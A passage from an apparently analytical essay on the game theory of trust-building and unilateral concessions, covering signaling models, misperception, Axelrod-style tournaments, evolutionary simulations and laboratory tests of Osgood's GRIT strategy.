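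Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, model a two-round game in which each player is either trustworthy or untrustworthy and knows only her own type. Both types get −1 if the other side exploits them and 0 if both sides defect. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while for an untrustworthy player these two payoffs are reversed. Payoffs in the first round are multiplied by α, so a small α makes the first round a small test before a more important decision.

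Trustworthy and untrustworthy players lose equally when the other side exploits them, but only untrustworthy players would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate with one. There may therefore be stakes at which only trustworthy players cooperate in the first round, so that the first move reveals a player's type.

Suppose that both players expect this, and let t be the chance that the other side is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player who defects in the first round gets 2α if the other side is trustworthy, and nothing afterwards. If she pretends to be trustworthy, she gets α in the first round against a trustworthy partner and −α against an untrustworthy one. A trustworthy partner then cooperates in the second round, where she can take 2. She prefers to defect at once if α is at least 2t. A trustworthy player who cooperates loses α if the other side is untrustworthy, but gets 2α now and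 2 in the second round if the other side is trustworthy. She prefers to cooperate if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t), or at any stakes if t is one half or more.

If t is 0.3, the first-round stakes must be between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second round. If t is 0.1, they must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times as large. Kydd emphasises that in the model some range of stakes works however low trust is. This contradicts an objection from offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of each other's intentions. They had argued that a concession is either so small that a hostile state would also make it, or so risky that a well-meaning state would not. At low trust, though, the range is very narrow, so a player who misjudges t or the stakes could easily miss it.

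A trustworthy player may risk cooperating even if she expects to lose in the first round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, explain this by the value of keeping an option open. If she cooperates now, she can have mutual cooperation later if the other side turns out to be trustworthy, and she can defect in the second round if it does not. If she defects at the start, she gives up the chance of mutual cooperation.

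Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, and found effects in the direction Kydd predicted. When first-round stakes were a fifth of those in the second round, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, but when the stakes were twice as high, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes. With the highest initial trust and the best stakes, only 54% of these pairs cooperated in the second round. With an initial trust of one third, 60% to 80% failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Participants saw every first move correctly, so misreading cannot explain the failures. Yoder and Haynes attribute many of them to players who were more pessimistic than the evidence justified. Students playing for about a dollar a round may not be a good guide to how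 governments behave.

### What remains of the signal after misreading

In practice, the two types rarely behave so differently that one move settles the matter. Suppose that Ben thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Ann is trustworthy. He believes that a trustworthy player would make a certain concession with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy player with probability 0.2. If Ann makes it and he sees it correctly, Bayes' rule gives a new level of trust of

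(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38,

or about 0.63. If he expects only a trustworthy Ann to cooperate, this takes him past the one half he needs in the assurance game, so one concession is enough to change his mind.

Now suppose A is 0.3 and B is 0.1, and Ben knows both values. If Ann is trustworthy, he sees a concession with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58. If she is untrustworthy, he sees one with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.22. After seeing a concession, his trust rises to 0.174/0.328, or about 0.53, barely above one half. If he sees a hostile act instead, his trust falls to about 0.19, even though Ann may have conceded.

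Here, seeing a concession that wasn't made now does more damage than missing a real one. If B is zero, any concession Ben sees must be real, and his trust rises to 0.63 even if he misses 30% of concessions. If A is 0.1 and B is 0.3, his trust reaches only 0.44 and he still defects. An initiator who wants to change Ben's beliefs should therefore choose acts that a hostile player's moves could not resemble, even if Ben sometimes misses them.

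More concessions can make up for random misreading. If each one is independent of the last, two correctly read concessions raise Ben's trust to 0.87, while at A = 0.3 and B = 0.1 he needs to see three to reach about the same level. But repetition helps only slowly if Ben believes that an untrustworthy Ann would concede almost as readily to trick him. If he puts that probability at 0.7 rather than 0.2, even a correctly read concession raises his trust only from 0.3 to 0.33. Ann would then do better to make a concession that Ben agrees a hostile player would not make.

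### Why a reply in kind reveals less

If Ben concedes first and Ann returns the concession, he learns less about her than if she had gone first. An untrustworthy player also has reason to return it, because Ben may then keep conceding. Suppose a trustworthy player would return the concession with probability 0.95 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.8. Ann's reply then raises Ben's trust from 0.3 to only 0.34.

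*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) models this problem in foreign policy. If a state firmly rewards cooperation and punishes its absence, even hostile states have a strong incentive to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals little about their intentions. If the state responds less firmly, it learns more from another state's cooperation but loses cooperation from hostile states in the meantime.

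The formula for the value of a concession points to the same trade-off, because a very responsive partner makes concessions worthwhile but harder to interpret. If Ben's r₂ is well above c/b, Ann gains from conceding even if she cares only about her own payoff, so Ben has little reason to read goodwill into her concession. If r₂ is below c/b, a purely selfish Ann who knew it would not concede, so Ben learns more about her when she does. For this reason, the early steps of Osgood's GRIT, which do not depend on any answer from the other side, should be more informative than replies. That holds only if a hostile side would be unwilling to take the same steps, and it may lose very little by taking a small one.

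### Perceptual dilemmas

The two effects of a concession matter to different degrees in different conflicts. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defines a perceptual dilemma for two rivals who choose whether to arm. Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to all other outcomes, and both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms. But each believes that the other side would most like to be the only one that arms. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, Ben's mistake about Ann looks like this:

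| Outcome | Worth to Ann | What Ben believes it is worth to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Only Ben cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ann cooperates | −1 | −1 |

Ann makes the same mistake about Ben. Each expects the other to defect, so each defects, and each defection seems to confirm what the other believed.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, Ben's belief about Ann would be correct. Neither player would be trustworthy in Kydd's sense, so a concession could not show that either was. It could still be worthwhile, but Ben would keep cooperating only as long as he had something to lose by defecting. In a perceptual dilemma, a concession can correct a false belief. Once both beliefs are correct, each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, even without a threat of retaliation.

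Initiatives should therefore work better in a perceptual dilemma, and Plous (1987) found that they did in an experiment reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. Plous later suggested that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could resolve such a dilemma. Clarity reduces misreading, and a time limit caps what the initiator can lose, which may persuade a frightened government to begin. But the limit also makes the initiative less risky for a hostile government to imitate, and in Kydd's model the other side learns nothing from a concession that risks too little.

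A player in a lock-in can't easily tell which kind of dilemma she is in, because Ben defects in both. A concession is partly a way to find out, and how much she could lose by trying it depends on how dangerous it is to be wrong.

### Going first when the other side may misread

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study what happens when one side can misread a move that should reassure it. In their model, the first player acts and the second responds to what he thinks he saw. Both may have the preferences of the assurance game, but each fears that the other will be hostile whatever happens. The second player may mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one, but never the reverse, so B is zero.

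With the same assurance-game payoffs as before, Ann should cooperate in a simultaneous game only if she thinks the chance that Ben is hostile is at most 50%. If she goes first and he reads her move correctly, this limit rises to 67%, because a well-meaning Ben will see that she has cooperated and do the same. If he misreads 30% of peaceful acts as hostile and responds with hostility, the limit falls to 52%. If he misreads 60%, it falls to 17%. Going first makes it easier for Ann to cooperate than in the simultaneous game as long as Ben misreads fewer than one in three peaceful acts.

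Acemoglu and Wolitzky also repeat the game, with the players taking turns to go first. The outcome then depends heavily on whether both sides learn of a misreading. If Ann can see that Ben has misread her, she understands why he turns hostile and keeps acting peacefully until he reads her correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two well-meaning players who can see when they have been misread eventually settle into peace, however many misreadings they start with. A side that plans an initiative therefore has good reason to find out how the other side understood each step before interpreting the response.

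A single misreading at the start can trap both sides in permanent hostility if Ann cannot see that it happened. Suppose each side initially sees a 30% chance that the other is hostile, the misreading rate is 10%, and the payoffs are the same. If Ben misreads Ann's first peaceful act, he puts the chance that she is hostile at 81% and turns hostile. Ann sees only his hostility. She allows for a misreading by either of them, but still puts the chance that he is hostile at 69%. This is above the 63% at which she would stop acting peacefully, so she turns hostile too. After that, neither learns anything more, because both expect even a well-meaning player to respond to a hostile act with hostility.

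More frequent misreading can prevent this trap. When the misreading rate is 20%, Ann puts the chance that Ben is hostile at only 54%, because an innocent explanation is more likely. This is below her limit of 58%, so she tries another peaceful act.

The same reasoning can justify an unprompted concession after a long conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider players who remember only the other side's latest opening move, much as a new generation may know that a feud exists without knowing how it began. The longer a conflict could have been going on, the less a player can infer from it about either side, because by now a misreading would probably have started one even between two well-meaning sides. At some point the player whose turn it is to go first decides that peace is worth another try and acts peacefully whatever she last saw. With the numbers above, this happens every three rounds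 if the players misread one peaceful act in ten, and every twenty-five rounds if they misread one in a hundred.

Rarer misreadings thus start fewer conflicts but make each one last longer. In this example, two well-meaning sides spend about 19% of rounds in conflict when they misread one peaceful act in ten, and still about 12% when they misread one in a hundred. Kydd expected such tragic conflicts to become a small share of all conflicts as information improved. That holds in his one-shot game, but not when the players meet repeatedly and forget how their conflict began.

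## Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations

The calculations so far have matched Ann with one partner whose strategy is known or is one of a few possibilities. In a computer tournament, every strategy plays every other, and the organisers rank them by average payoff. A strategy therefore has to cope with many kinds of partner, including some designed without it in mind.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

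Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's first tournament. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that cooperated at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and there were no errors in play. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, came first. According to *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003), Axelrod gave all entrants to the second tournament full information about the first. Sixty-two programs entered, and he again added the random one. He kept the length of the matches secret so that nobody could plan to defect at the end. Tit-for-tat won again.

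Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring a partner. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it can never receive T more often than S. It won because most partners ended up cooperating with it, while more aggressive programs beat individual partners but earned little from them.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, averaging 2.88 points a round out of the 3 that unbroken cooperation would earn. Otto Borufsen's program k42r, which originally came third, won another 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it also has routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections, and it stops cooperating with partners that seem random or mostly hostile. Borufsen's program might have won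 the original tournament and become famous instead of tit-for-tat if the random numbers had been different.

The entrants also suited tit-for-tat. They cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Their programmers knew how the first tournament had ended, and many had written programs that resembled tit-for-tat or worked well with it. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with every possible set of one to four additional strategies from a pool of 209, nearly 79 million tournaments in all. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added. When they added all 209 at once, it came 57th out of 272.

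### Tournaments with errors

In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod describes rerunning the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive each move. Tit-for-tat still won, because many of the other programs were even worse at ending a cycle of retaliation.

In the second tournament, by contrast, tit-for-tat fell to 28th out of 63 when Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed. Matches averaged 151 rounds, so a typical match contained only about three errors. The top three places went to programs that had originally finished 47th, 43rd and 36th. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly below the average of 65%, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Knight and colleagues take this as support for an earlier finding that, under noise, programs do better if they cooperate slightly less than the other entrants.

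In *When in Doubt*, however, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) used a tournament to look for strategies that do well when noise makes it hard to monitor a partner. The effective strategies were generally generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. Tit-for-tat, which gives back what it gets, performed rather poorly.

The choice of entrants probably explains much of this disagreement. Axelrod's 63 programs were written for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that many would have been more forgiving if their programmers had expected noise. Generosity is wasted on a program that never returns to cooperation after an accident. A program can also forgive too much. Champion, which ignores any defection by a partner that has cooperated at least 60% of the time, came second in Axelrod's tournament but 44th in the noisy rerun.

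Wu and Axelrod tested more moderate remedies by adding generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat to the same 63 programs. Generous tit-for-tat did very well when the other players had not adapted to noise. Once they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting them exploit it.

Contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. Suppose Ann is contrite and Ben plays ordinary tit-for-tat. If Ben defects by accident, Ann considers herself provoked and defects in return. Ben copies her, she treats his defection as a new offence, and they keep taking turns defecting. If Ann were generous instead, she would sooner or later let one of his defections pass, whoever had made the original mistake. When all the players are contrite, each corrects their own mistakes, so nobody needs to forgive at random.

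Wu and Axelrod also found that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. This is consistent with Dal Bó and Pujals's proof that the strategy can resist any rivals once it is already common. In a tournament, it also meets persistent defectors and tries to cooperate with them every other round.

Real errors may mostly harm or mostly help the other side, and *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Signorino, 1996) compares the two. Harmful errors make easily provoked strategies retaliate, though generosity and contrition can reduce the effect. Helpful errors can move forgiving strategies out of mutual defection or out-of-step retaliation, much as a deliberate concession would, but they also expose those strategies to exploitation. Contrite tit-for-tat was among the best performers overall, a result that applies only to players who can tell when they have made a mistake.

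Later researchers have tried to make their results depend less on one set of entrants. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) reports tournaments among random groups of 3 to 195 strategies, with each strategy playing in about 5,000 tournaments of each type, with and without noise. Knight and colleagues conclude that a player should be quick to retaliate in short matches, be generous in noisy ones, and adjust to how cooperative the others are.

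### Telling accidents from intentions

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random because it cannot distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. Au and Nau tried to improve on this with Derived Belief Strategy, a program that learns how its partner normally behaves by recording what the partner does after each combination of moves. Suppose Ben has always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, and then he defects. The program keeps treating him as a cooperator for a few rounds instead of retaliating at once. If he returns to his usual pattern, it attributes the defection to noise. If he keeps defecting, it revises its model of him and chooses its moves accordingly.

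Au and Nau entered the program in a 2005 competition with 165 entrants, where each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite without either player knowing. A player whose cooperation had been switched to defection therefore had no reason to be contrite, and couldn't explain the retaliation that followed. If Ben played tit-for-tat and retaliated against a defection the program had not intended, the program treated his retaliation as another possible accident and kept cooperating, which ended the cycle of retaliation.

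The best version of the program came third, with an average score of 408. The top two programs, which scored 434 and 414, were "masters". Each competitor could submit up to 20 programs, and two teams had each entered a master with 19 "slaves" that sacrificed their own scores to feed it points. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if each of these teams had been limited to ten programs. But apart from the two masters, the best program by anyone else scored 397, so the extra reasoning added less than 3% to the score.

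The approach has since done well against other opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 tournaments with 5% errors, in which Derived Belief Strategy had the highest median payoff, ahead of strategies trained by computer specifically for noisy games. The programs that beat the most opponents in individual matches, including constant defection, again had poor total payoffs.

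By waiting for more evidence, the program loses a few points whenever a partner really has turned hostile. Au and Nau think this loss is worth accepting because, in their experience, cooperation is hard to restore once both sides are defecting. They also say that the method works best with predictable partners. Tit-for-tat is easy to model, while a partner who forgives at random gives the program fewer firm rules for spotting an anomaly. A partner who understood the method could also defect now and then and have the program treat it as an accident.

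### Evolutionary simulations

In an evolutionary simulation, strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation, so the mix of partners changes. Axelrod ran such a simulation with the entrants to his second tournament. He reports in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that Harrington, a program that had come eighth by exploiting weaker ones, spread at first, then declined as the programs it exploited died out.

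In their 1992 paper *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of about a hundred (p, q) strategies, nearly all chosen at random, that included a slightly error-prone tit-for-tat. Strategies close to constant defection spread first by exploiting the many indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators were gone, the defectors earned little from one another. The few remaining tit-for-tat players lost almost nothing to the defectors and did well among themselves, so they took over. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced them, forgiving about a third of defections, the most a player can safely forgive with Axelrod's payoffs. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that tit-for-tat makes it possible for cooperation to evolve but is not the final outcome.

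Payoffs from a later study show why the strict strategy has to come first. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied 26 strategies for players who take turns. One of them, Forgiver, returns cooperation and answers a defection by defecting once. It then cooperates again, even if the other player has defected in the meantime. The table gives the total payoff to the strategy in each row over 100 rounds, with b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 5%.

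| | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat | Against Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 10.0 | 24.8 | 148.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5.1 | 104.5 | 178.1 |
| Forgiver | −36.1 | 163.5 | 174.8 |

Suppose that a share x of a population plays tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects. Tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors, and so spread, if

104.5x + 5.1(1 − x) > 24.8x + 10.0(1 − x),

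which holds when x is above about 6%. The same calculation for Forgiver gives 64%. A tit-for-tat player earns only 4.9 less against a defector than another defector would, whereas Forgiver's repeated offers cost it 46.1. So a small group of tit-for-tat players can establish cooperation where a small group of Forgivers would die out.

Once tit-for-tat is common, the advantage reverses. Two tit-for-tat players earn only 104.5 each because they cannot correct errors, while a lone Forgiver among them earns 163.5. With only these two strategies present, Forgiver spreads until it makes up about 95% of the population. Defectors cannot then return, since they would earn less than the Forgivers. Harsh strategies are therefore better at establishing cooperation, and milder ones are better at maintaining it. But a strategy can spread among defectors and still fail to maintain cooperation. A player who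 never cooperates again after a single defection can spread from a share of only 3%, but two such players earn just 28.1 each because an error soon ends their cooperation permanently.

Zagorsky and colleagues also ran all 26 strategies together from 10,000 random starting mixtures. In 77% of the runs, the population settled into a cooperative mixture that was about 83% Forgiver. In the rest, the unforgiving strategy or constant defection took over. When they lowered b from 3 to 2, only a third of the runs ended in cooperation, so forgiveness succeeds only where cooperation is valuable enough. These runs began with some of every strategy, including many cooperative ones, so Forgiver never had to start in a population of defectors.

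Despite the split between establishing and keeping cooperation, unprompted concessions can make sense between two parties who distrust each other. Each has only one partner, who may well respond, whereas a rare strategy in a population of defectors meets hardly anyone who will respond to it. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and she must choose one strategy for all 100 rounds. By the figures in the table, she does better with Forgiver than with tit-for-tat if she thinks there is at least a 41% chance that Ben plays tit-for-tat. Below that, she should choose a stricter strategy.

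That figure also depends on the players taking turns, because two Forgivers who move at the same time cannot end an echo.

How forgiving a strategy should be also depends on how much an exploited player loses. In a 2020 student paper, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers simulated players who moved around a grid, died if they ran out of energy and reproduced if they had enough. Earlier simulations of such worlds without errors had favoured cooperators who never forgave. With errors, highly generous strategies did far better, and harsher conditions favoured more generous strategies. Contrite strategies did best when errors or potential defectors were especially common.

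Gevers made conditions harsher partly by lowering S, an exploited player's payoff. A lower S also means that a defector who returns to cooperation loses more when the partner retaliates. In an error-free game between two fixed partners with his payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 0, the highest rate at which a player can safely forgive defections rises from 33% at S = 0 to 60% at S = −2.5. This may partly explain why generosity did well, although his players moved about and changed partners.

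### Initiatives in the tournaments

Most programs in these tournaments either copy their partner in some way or decide when to forgive. A few make cooperative moves during a quarrel, and these have done well in large tournaments. In Knight and colleagues' error-free tournament of 272 strategies, computer-trained strategies took eleven of the top sixteen places. People designed the other five, each of which has some way of ending a quarrel. Omega tit-for-tat, in third place, cooperates an extra time when it detects alternating defections. Two versions of a strategy called Gradual came ninth and fourteenth. Gradual punishes its partner for longer after each new defection, but then cooperates twice in a row whatever the partner does. As the earlier example of Ann's two concessions showed, this is what it takes to bring a tit-for-tat partner out of mutual defection. The other two human-designed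 strategies were Derived Belief Strategy and Borufsen's k42r.

Borufsen's program also kept its advantage over tit-for-tat when moves could go wrong. Among the 272 strategies, it came 25th with 1% errors and 21st with 5%, while tit-for-tat came 70th and 69th. This is probably the tournaments' best evidence for initiatives, but it is indirect because the program differs from tit-for-tat in several ways, including its readiness to give up on hostile partners, and the rankings cannot separate their effects.

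Even these programs do much less than Osgood's GRIT calls for. They make one or two cooperative moves and then go back to reacting, but Osgood wanted a side to keep making concessions for a considerable time without a response. The programs also cannot start with a small concession, because all cooperative moves in a tournament are the same size. A partner could not learn much about motives from a concession either, because every program plays for the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

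The programs also cannot announce a concession or explain a mistake. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the First World War, in which German shells suddenly landed near British and German infantry standing in the open on their parapets. A German soldier climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the British believed him because his unit had behaved peacefully before. In the tournaments, a program in his position could only cooperate in later rounds, and its partner might not recognize that the earlier defection was a mistake.

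## Laboratory tests of unprompted concessions

People in a laboratory can announce a concession or start with a small one, neither of which the tournament programs could do. From the 1960s, psychologists used games with human subjects to test Osgood's proposal. In most of these experiments, the subject played with a simulated partner whose strategy the experimenters had chosen. Some subjects had a conciliatory partner and others one that played tit-for-tat, and the experimenters compared how often each group cooperated. They added no noise, so subjects saw their partner's moves correctly.

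### Arms races in miniature

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player either cooperates fully or defects fully. In the mid-1960s, Marc Pilisuk and his colleagues designed a version in which each player chose how far to cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 20. They presented it as an arms race in which players could convert missiles to peaceful use. Players were still tempted to defect, but they could now make small concessions.

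A player can combine an initiative with reciprocity by making small gestures. Suppose Ann and Ben each convert 5 of their 20 missiles in every round. If each copies the other's last move, they stay at 5 indefinitely. If Ben instead converts one missile more than Ann did in the last round, and Ann keeps copying him, the number rises by one every two rounds until Ann converts all 20 in round 30. Ben never exceeds Ann's last move by more than one missile, and he rearms if she does.

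Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick used a game of this kind for their 1968 test of Osgood's proposal. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) describes more complex versions. In some, a player could ask to inspect the other's weapons before moving, and the other could refuse. In others, a player could launch a surprise attack that ended the game. Pairs of real subjects often used the inspections to deceive each other. Some attacked first out of fear, even when the attack had almost no chance of succeeding.

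In two conditions, Pilisuk replaced one player with a stooge who followed either a matching strategy or a conciliatory one. Both strategies moved subjects markedly toward disarmament. This is evidence that a steady partner can bring people to cooperate, but it gives little reason to prefer concessions to matching.

### Lindskold's experiments

The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested GRIT in a series of experiments that began in the 1970s. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) examined how a side should behave before it starts to make concessions. In the experiment, 60 women played a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. At first, the women threatened to take ten points from the opponent if it did not cooperate. When a woman carried out her threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20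 points from her in return. After this phase, the opponent sent a series of honest promises to cooperate.

In the first block of trials with promises, subjects cooperated more if the opponent had earlier taken ten points than if it had taken five or twenty. This advantage then disappeared. Lindskold and colleagues suspected it disappeared because the opponent never punished subjects who took advantage of a promise. But by then all the subjects were receiving the same honest promises, so the earlier penalties may have mattered less as subjects gained newer evidence about the opponent.

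An opponent that had not retaliated at all was not significantly less effective than one that had retaliated equally, but the experiment was too small to make much of that. If the 60 subjects were divided evenly, each of the four levels of retaliation had 15. If subjects' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, two levels would have had to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

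Because the opponent never punished exploitation, subjects lost nothing by defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, a subject earns 3 per round by always defecting against a partner who always cooperates, compared with 2 by cooperating. Subjects who cooperate with such a partner must do so out of goodwill, a sense of fairness, or fear that the partner will change its behaviour.

All these experiments judge a strategy by how much the subject cooperates, but someone choosing a strategy would also want to know what it earns. Suppose a tit-for-tat player gets subjects to cooperate in half of all rounds, and therefore cooperates in about half of them herself. She earns 3 × 0.5 − 0.5, or 1 per round. A player who always cooperates and gets subjects to do so in 60% of rounds earns 3 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.8. She would need subjects to cooperate in more than two thirds of rounds to earn more than the tit-for-tat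 player. A player using GRIT should give up less than one who always cooperates, because GRIT allows retaliation, but a higher cooperation rate alone doesn't prove that GRIT earns more than tit-for-tat.

### What an announcement adds

An announcement can save the initiator from any loss. In the earlier example, Ann ended a lock-in with Ben, who played tit-for-tat, by cooperating twice. She lost 1 in the first round because Ben could not respond until the second. If she announces her move and Ben believes her, he can cooperate in the same round, and she earns 2 instead of −1. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ben still has a reason to wait, because he would earn 3 by defecting while she cooperates. In an assurance game, he would rather cooperate immediately.

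This assumes that Ben believes Ann, and if both players move at the same time, he also takes a risk by acting on her announcement. With the assurance-game payoffs used earlier (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting the other, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited), Ben should cooperate only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she will keep her word. If Ann moves first and he can see what she has done, he no longer needs to trust her word, and she takes all the risk. This gives a trustworthy partner all the assurance he needs for that round, but it also lets an untrustworthy partner exploit her without risk.

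The wording of an announcement changes what the other side can learn from it. If Ann says "I will cooperate in the next round" and then defects, Ben knows she broke her promise. If she says "I will cooperate if you will" and then defects, she may have lied or she may have doubted that he would cooperate, and when they move at the same time, he cannot tell which. An unconditional promise is easier to test, and a series of kept promises gives Ben better evidence than a series of conditional offers that nobody took up. A conditional offer also leaves each of them waiting for a sign from the other, which is how they got stuck.

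Communication can reduce conflict even without a concession. In a later experiment based on an arms-race model by Baliga and Sjöström, players who could exchange messages were less likely to choose strategies that led to an arms race. This held even when the only equilibrium without messages was for both players to choose such strategies. The messages were not binding, which makes them "cheap talk" in standard theory. If a GRIT partner that announces its moves does better than a silent tit-for-tat partner, the reason may therefore be its announcements rather than its concessions. A fair comparison would need a tit-for-tat player that announced its rule and kept to it.

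However, real players are not always honest, as Pilisuk's inspection games showed. In the 1976 experiment, Lindskold and colleagues made sure that the opponent kept its promises. Subjects didn't know this at the start, but after receiving several promises they could learn to rely on the next. A real initiator must be willing to keep her promises after the other side has exploited her once or twice, when she has most reason to break them.

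### Retaliation and delay

Since GRIT allows retaliation, experimenters have also tested whether adding tit-for-tat improves it. In a 1995 experiment, 120 subjects played a prisoner's dilemma with six levels of choice against a simulated partner. The partner used either GRIT or GRIT combined with tit-for-tat, with varying amounts of communication. Adding tit-for-tat gave no advantage.

Every subject met a partner who used GRIT, so this result doesn't show that GRIT is better than tit-for-tat. It also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If half the subjects faced each strategy and their cooperation rates again had a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of 5 points and could easily have missed one of 9.

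A combined strategy may add little because partial retaliation can be enough to deter exploitation. With b = 3 and c = 1, the ceiling on generosity implies that a subject does better by cooperating if her partner punishes more than one defection in three. Punishing every defection would only lower her payoff from exploitation further.

The timing of a reply may also matter. Tit-for-tat combines immediate retaliation with an immediate return to cooperation. In *Reciprocity and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Komorita, Hilty and Parks (1991) separately varied how quickly the partner did each.

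A slow reply can discourage an initiator. Suppose Ann and Ben are stuck in mutual defection, and Ben copies Ann's moves with a delay of either one round or two. Ann decides to cooperate from now on.

| Round | Ann's payoff if Ben replies after one round | Ann's total | Ann's payoff if Ben replies after two rounds | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
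| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The delay lowers her total payoff by only 3, which is little in a long game. But because of the delay, she also sees Ben defect twice in a row while she cooperates. If she takes the second defection as his answer and gives up before round 3, her losses will seem to confirm that he cannot be trusted, although he was about to cooperate. Osgood's advice to continue for a considerable time without a response protects against this mistake. It is equally important for the side receiving an initiative to answer it quickly.

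Locey and Rachlin (2011), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Cooperation*, noted that parties in a conflict often respond to a failed punishment by making the next one heavier. They proposed shortening the delay before punishment instead, as a potentially less harmful way to make it effective, and tested the idea with people who played against a tit-for-tat computer. Governments may find it harder to reply quickly than people in a laboratory do, because officials need time to agree on what the other side has done.

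### What each superpower preferred

Lindskold's experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can always gain by exploiting a concession. Plous questioned whether the nuclear arms race had this structure. In 1985, Plous reported a survey of the United States Senate and of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and a review of public statements by American and Soviet leaders. The results suggested that the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, in which each side misjudged what the other wanted.

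A weakness of this evidence is that politicians have good reason to say their country prefers mutual disarmament, whether or not it does. If both sides exaggerated their goodwill and judged the other's intentions correctly, surveys would show the same pattern as in a perceptual dilemma. Public declarations have the same problem, and people standing in for Soviet leaders could only estimate what those leaders wanted.

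For the 1993 article, Plous also surveyed outsiders, asking members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. Plous accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that a perceptual dilemma had become the better model. If so, the same initiative might have been less likely to succeed in an earlier decade than in a later one.

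Another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups, produced less favourable results. Respondents more often described the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. Many saw both superpowers as aggressive and did not think a nuclear war unlikely. Outsiders have less reason than the rivals to flatter either side, but they also know less about what each side wants. If the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, these respondents had misjudged them much as the superpowers had misjudged each other.

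### Concessions in a perceptual dilemma

In the 1987 experiment, Plous tested whether people respond differently to initiatives in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma. Subjects played one of the two games against one of two strategies. Status Quo matched the subject's moves, while Disarmament Initiatives cooperated unconditionally for a period before it began matching. Since both strategies ended in matching, the experiment isolated the effect of the opening concessions better than a comparison between GRIT and tit-for-tat, which differ in several ways.

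The Status Quo condition kept subjects competitive in both the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma, in their attitudes and emotions as well as their play. The Disarmament Initiatives condition produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose a partner cooperates unconditionally for five rounds and then copies the subject's last move for ten. The table compares three ways the subject could respond. It uses donation-game payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and assurance-game payoffs for the actual preferences of a subject in a perceptual dilemma.

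| Subject's moves | Total in the prisoner's dilemma | Total in the perceptual dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 30 | 30 |
| Defects in the first four rounds, then cooperates | 34 | 26 |
| Defects in every round | 15 | 5 |

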